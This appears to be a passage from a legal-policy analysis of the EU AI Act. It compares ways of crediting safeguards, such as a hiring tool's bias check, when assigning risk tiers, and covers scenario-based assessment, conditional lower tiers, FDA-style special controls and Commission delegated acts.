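Novelli, Casolari and colleagues proposed a more flexible way to assess risk under the AI Act in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (2023) and developed it in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024). They proposed assessing AI in concrete scenarios instead of relying only on broad fields of use, and adapted a framework that climate scientists use for risks such as flooding.

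The framework has four determinants of risk. Hazard is the source of possible harm, exposure is who or what the harm could reach, vulnerability is how badly it would affect them, and response is the set of measures that counteract the risk. An assessor examines what drives each determinant and how they interact. Because response is one of the determinants, safeguards enter the assessment from the start, and a poor one can add to the risk. For instance, a review that recruiters wrongly trust may be worse than none if it leads the employer to drop other checks.

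The 2023 paper uses large language models as its example. Such a model might pose little risk when drafting routine letters and much more when advising patients, so a single category for the technology would fit neither use well. The 2024 paper adds a proportionality test, which weighs the interests a system threatens against those it serves.

The same hiring tool could come out very differently for two employers, as in these hypothetical scenarios:

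| Determinant | Supermarket chain | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Scores disadvantage older applicants | The same |
| Exposure | 200,000 applicants a year | 40 applicants a year |
| Vulnerability | Many need work quickly | Most already have a job |
| Response | Bias check, but recruiters read only the top CVs | Bias check, and a manager interviews everyone |

At the error rates in the worked example, the supermarket's tool with the bias check would still unfairly reject about two applicants a year. The engineering firm's tool would do so less than once in a thousand years, before counting the manager's interviews. An assessor could reasonably put the two uses in different tiers.

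The method reflects actual risk more closely than a list of uses does, but is hard to combine with the Act's division of responsibility. The provider has to classify the tool before selling it and may not know whether a customer will interview everyone. It would have to either assume the worst case, which removes most of the benefit, or leave the classification to each employer. The second option is better suited to duties on deployers, and the 2024 paper suggests that deployers could use the method to manage their own risks.

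Another difficulty is the amount of work required. Gasiola and colleagues, who cite the 2024 paper among attempts to formalise the balancing of rights, warn that measuring probability may require reviewing billions of records or tracing effects far downstream. One of their examples is estimating the chance that a résumé-scoring tool causes broader harm to society. Each additional scenario would add to this work.

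Scenarios also give providers more room for risk hacking. The hiring company could describe the engineering firm as its typical customer and mention the supermarket only briefly. A regulator could limit this by prescribing standard scenarios for each kind of product, including one with a careless user. Scholars who doubt that risk is a suitable measure for fundamental rights would still object to the whole approach.

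### A fixed tier with lighter duties

A simpler option is to leave the hiring tool in the high-risk tier and lighten some duties. The EU's amending regulation moved in this direction for regulated products. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission must now publish guidance to help companies meet the high-risk requirements for such products with as little burden as possible. That guidance will not cover the hiring tool, which is high-risk because of its use, and it does not reward individual providers for better safeguards.

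A version of the Act that rewarded safeguards could adjust how strict a duty is based on a safeguard's record. Suppose the hiring company has to test its bias check every three months but may switch to every six months after eight good results in a row. If the check then failed completely just after a test, up to 990 more applicants could be unfairly rejected before the next one, instead of 495. Whether saving four tests every two years justifies that added risk depends on what a test costs.

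If the check failed, the company would return to quarterly tests, and the authority would not need to reclassify anything. The company would already have logs, technical documentation and a duty to report serious incidents. Employers using the tool would keep the same duties throughout.

The reward for the provider is small. Its system still carries the high-risk label, which some customers avoid, and still needs a conformity assessment. DIHK and BSA asked for certain systems to be removed from the high-risk tier altogether, and lighter testing would not satisfy them.

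### A lower tier with conditions

A conditional lower tier would reward providers more. The hiring company would have to register its tool, report failures and have an independent body test the bias check. It would lose the lower tier if it broke these conditions.

American medical-device law also gives credit for safeguards. A new kind of device with no close predecessor starts in class III, the strictest class, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can place it in class II if "special controls" give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The FDA did this in 2018 for IDx-DR, AI software that detects a diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The controls for this kind of software include clinical performance data, user training and a protocol for deciding when a change could significantly affect safety. A product that does not comply with them does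 not qualify for class II.

The FDA sets these conditions for a whole kind of device after examining the evidence for the first one. This takes much more work than letting each provider classify its own system, and it requires a regulator whose staff can judge the evidence. It also lets later manufacturers know in advance what they must show.

Independent testing of the hiring tool would need a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that the bias check catches at least 99% of errors, a tester would have to present 299 known errors and the check would have to catch them all. A check with a true catch rate of 99.9% would pass this test about 74% of the time, but one at exactly 99% would pass only about 5% of the time. If the threshold were 95%, 59 errors would be enough, and a check with a 99% catch rate would pass 55% of the time. A larger sample that allowed a few misses would fail fewer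 good products but would cost more.

Repeated tests could use up the savings from a conditional tier. The Commission estimates that verifying a high-risk system costs €3,000 to €7,500. If an independent test of the bias check cost the same, quarterly tests would cost €12,000 to €30,000 a year. The upper figure is well above what the Commission expects all the high-risk duties to cost, including verification. Industry estimates of the cost of those duties are much higher, and if they are right, a conditional tier would still save money.

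Automatic loss of status can discourage incident reporting. If the hiring company lost the lower tier whenever it reported that its check had failed, it would have a reason not to look for failures. A better rule would automatically remove the lower tier from a company that missed a test, hid an incident or released an untested update, but not from one that promptly reported and repaired a fault.

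After the loss, the hiring company would need time to prepare documentation for the high-risk tier, perhaps the six months that the Code of Practice allows for replacing a reference model. But if the broken check stayed in use for those six months, about 990 more applicants would be unfairly rejected. The company should have to repair the check or suspend the ranking function immediately, even if it has longer to prepare the documentation. Employers would also need to be told immediately, because they might suddenly have a high-risk deployer's duties.

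### What the Commission can change by delegated act

The European Commission could give some credit for safeguards without a new law from Parliament and the Council, because it can use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption.

Under Article 7(1), the Commission may add or modify uses within the eight existing areas if they pose at least as much risk as those already listed. Article 7(3) lets it remove a use if the systems concerned no longer pose a significant risk and removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Article 7(2) lists the factors it must consider, including whether a person can override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm and how far existing EU law already prevents or minimises the risk. Safeguards can therefore affect which uses are listed, even though an individual provider's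 safeguards do not affect how it classifies its product.

If evidence showed that nearly all software for ranking job applicants had effective, independently tested bias checks, the Commission could consider removing that use from Annex III. But if the checks were effective only because the high-risk duties required them, removal would lower the level of protection, so the second condition would not be met.

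The Commission might instead remove from Annex III only ranking tools that had passed an independent test within the past year. A tool whose test had expired would automatically return to the high-risk tier. It is uncertain whether Article 7(3) allows this, because Annex III defines uses by their purpose, and a recent test result is not a purpose. Even if it does, the provider of a tool outside Annex III would have no duty under the Act to register it or report incidents, and the Commission cannot create such duties by editing the list.

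The exemption in Article 6(3) would be a better place for conditions, since providers of exempt systems must still meet documentation and registration requirements. The Commission can add conditions under Article 6(6), and it must delete an existing condition under Article 6(7) if the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, so the exemption can become stricter as well as more generous. For example, an independently tested safeguard could become a new condition for a system that drafts feedback on students' essays, if the system did not profile the students. The applicant-ranking tool could not benefit, because it profiles people.

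The EU treaties also limit the Commission to changing only non-essential elements of a law through delegated acts. A narrow new condition, backed by evidence about one kind of system, would probably respect that limit. But a general rule that good safeguards remove a system from the high-risk tier would change how the Act works, and opponents could argue in court that only the legislature may do that.

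### Manipulation, cost and failure

The table compares the five designs as they would apply to the hiring tool.

| Scheme | Credit for the hiring tool | Easiest way to manipulate it | Cost | If the bias check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped discount | One level at most | Claim procedures that exist mainly on paper | Low | The level stays until someone redoes the assessment |
| Outside controls only | None for the built-in check, some for an independent monitor | Exaggerate the monitor's independence | Medium | The class stays valid, because it never relied on the check |
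| Concrete scenarios | Depends on the employer | Choose favourable scenarios | High | The assessment is wrong until someone updates it |
| Lighter duties in a fixed tier | Less frequent testing | Present a poor record as a good one | Low | Full testing resumes |
| Conditional lower tier | Most high-risk duties end | Pass the test, then let the check weaken | High | The tool loses its status if monitoring finds the fault and the provider does not respond |

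The Canadian discount takes little work to apply because it relies on yes-or-no answers, but this also lets a department earn it without showing that a safeguard works. Requiring test results would make the discount harder to manipulate but more work to apply. A sliding scale could give departments less reason to look for one last point. If the discount grew steadily from 0% at half of the mitigation points to 15% at full marks, one extra point on the current scale would reduce the raw score by about 0.4%, whereas now it can trigger the whole 15%. A department just above a level boundary would still have some reason to look for that point.

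Ignoring built-in safeguards when assigning a risk tier gives the best protection if one fails, because the tier is set as though it had already failed. This approach suits boilers and infusion pumps, where engineers can add a separate safety device and test it. The hiring tool's main outside control is a recruiter who tends to follow its ranking, so a provider would earn little credit unless it paid for an independent monitor.

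The designs can also be combined. A legislature could accept only independently tested safeguards, as in the conditional tier, and let them lower a system's classification by at most one level, as Canada does. The cap would limit the damage from a bad test, but it would offer less protection in the EU than in Canada. Canada's system has four levels, all with bias testing and monitoring, whereas moving one level down from the EU's high-risk tier removes nearly all of the hiring tool's duties under the Act. To offer a similar discount, the EU would need an intermediate tier that kept at least the testing, monitoring and incident reporting.
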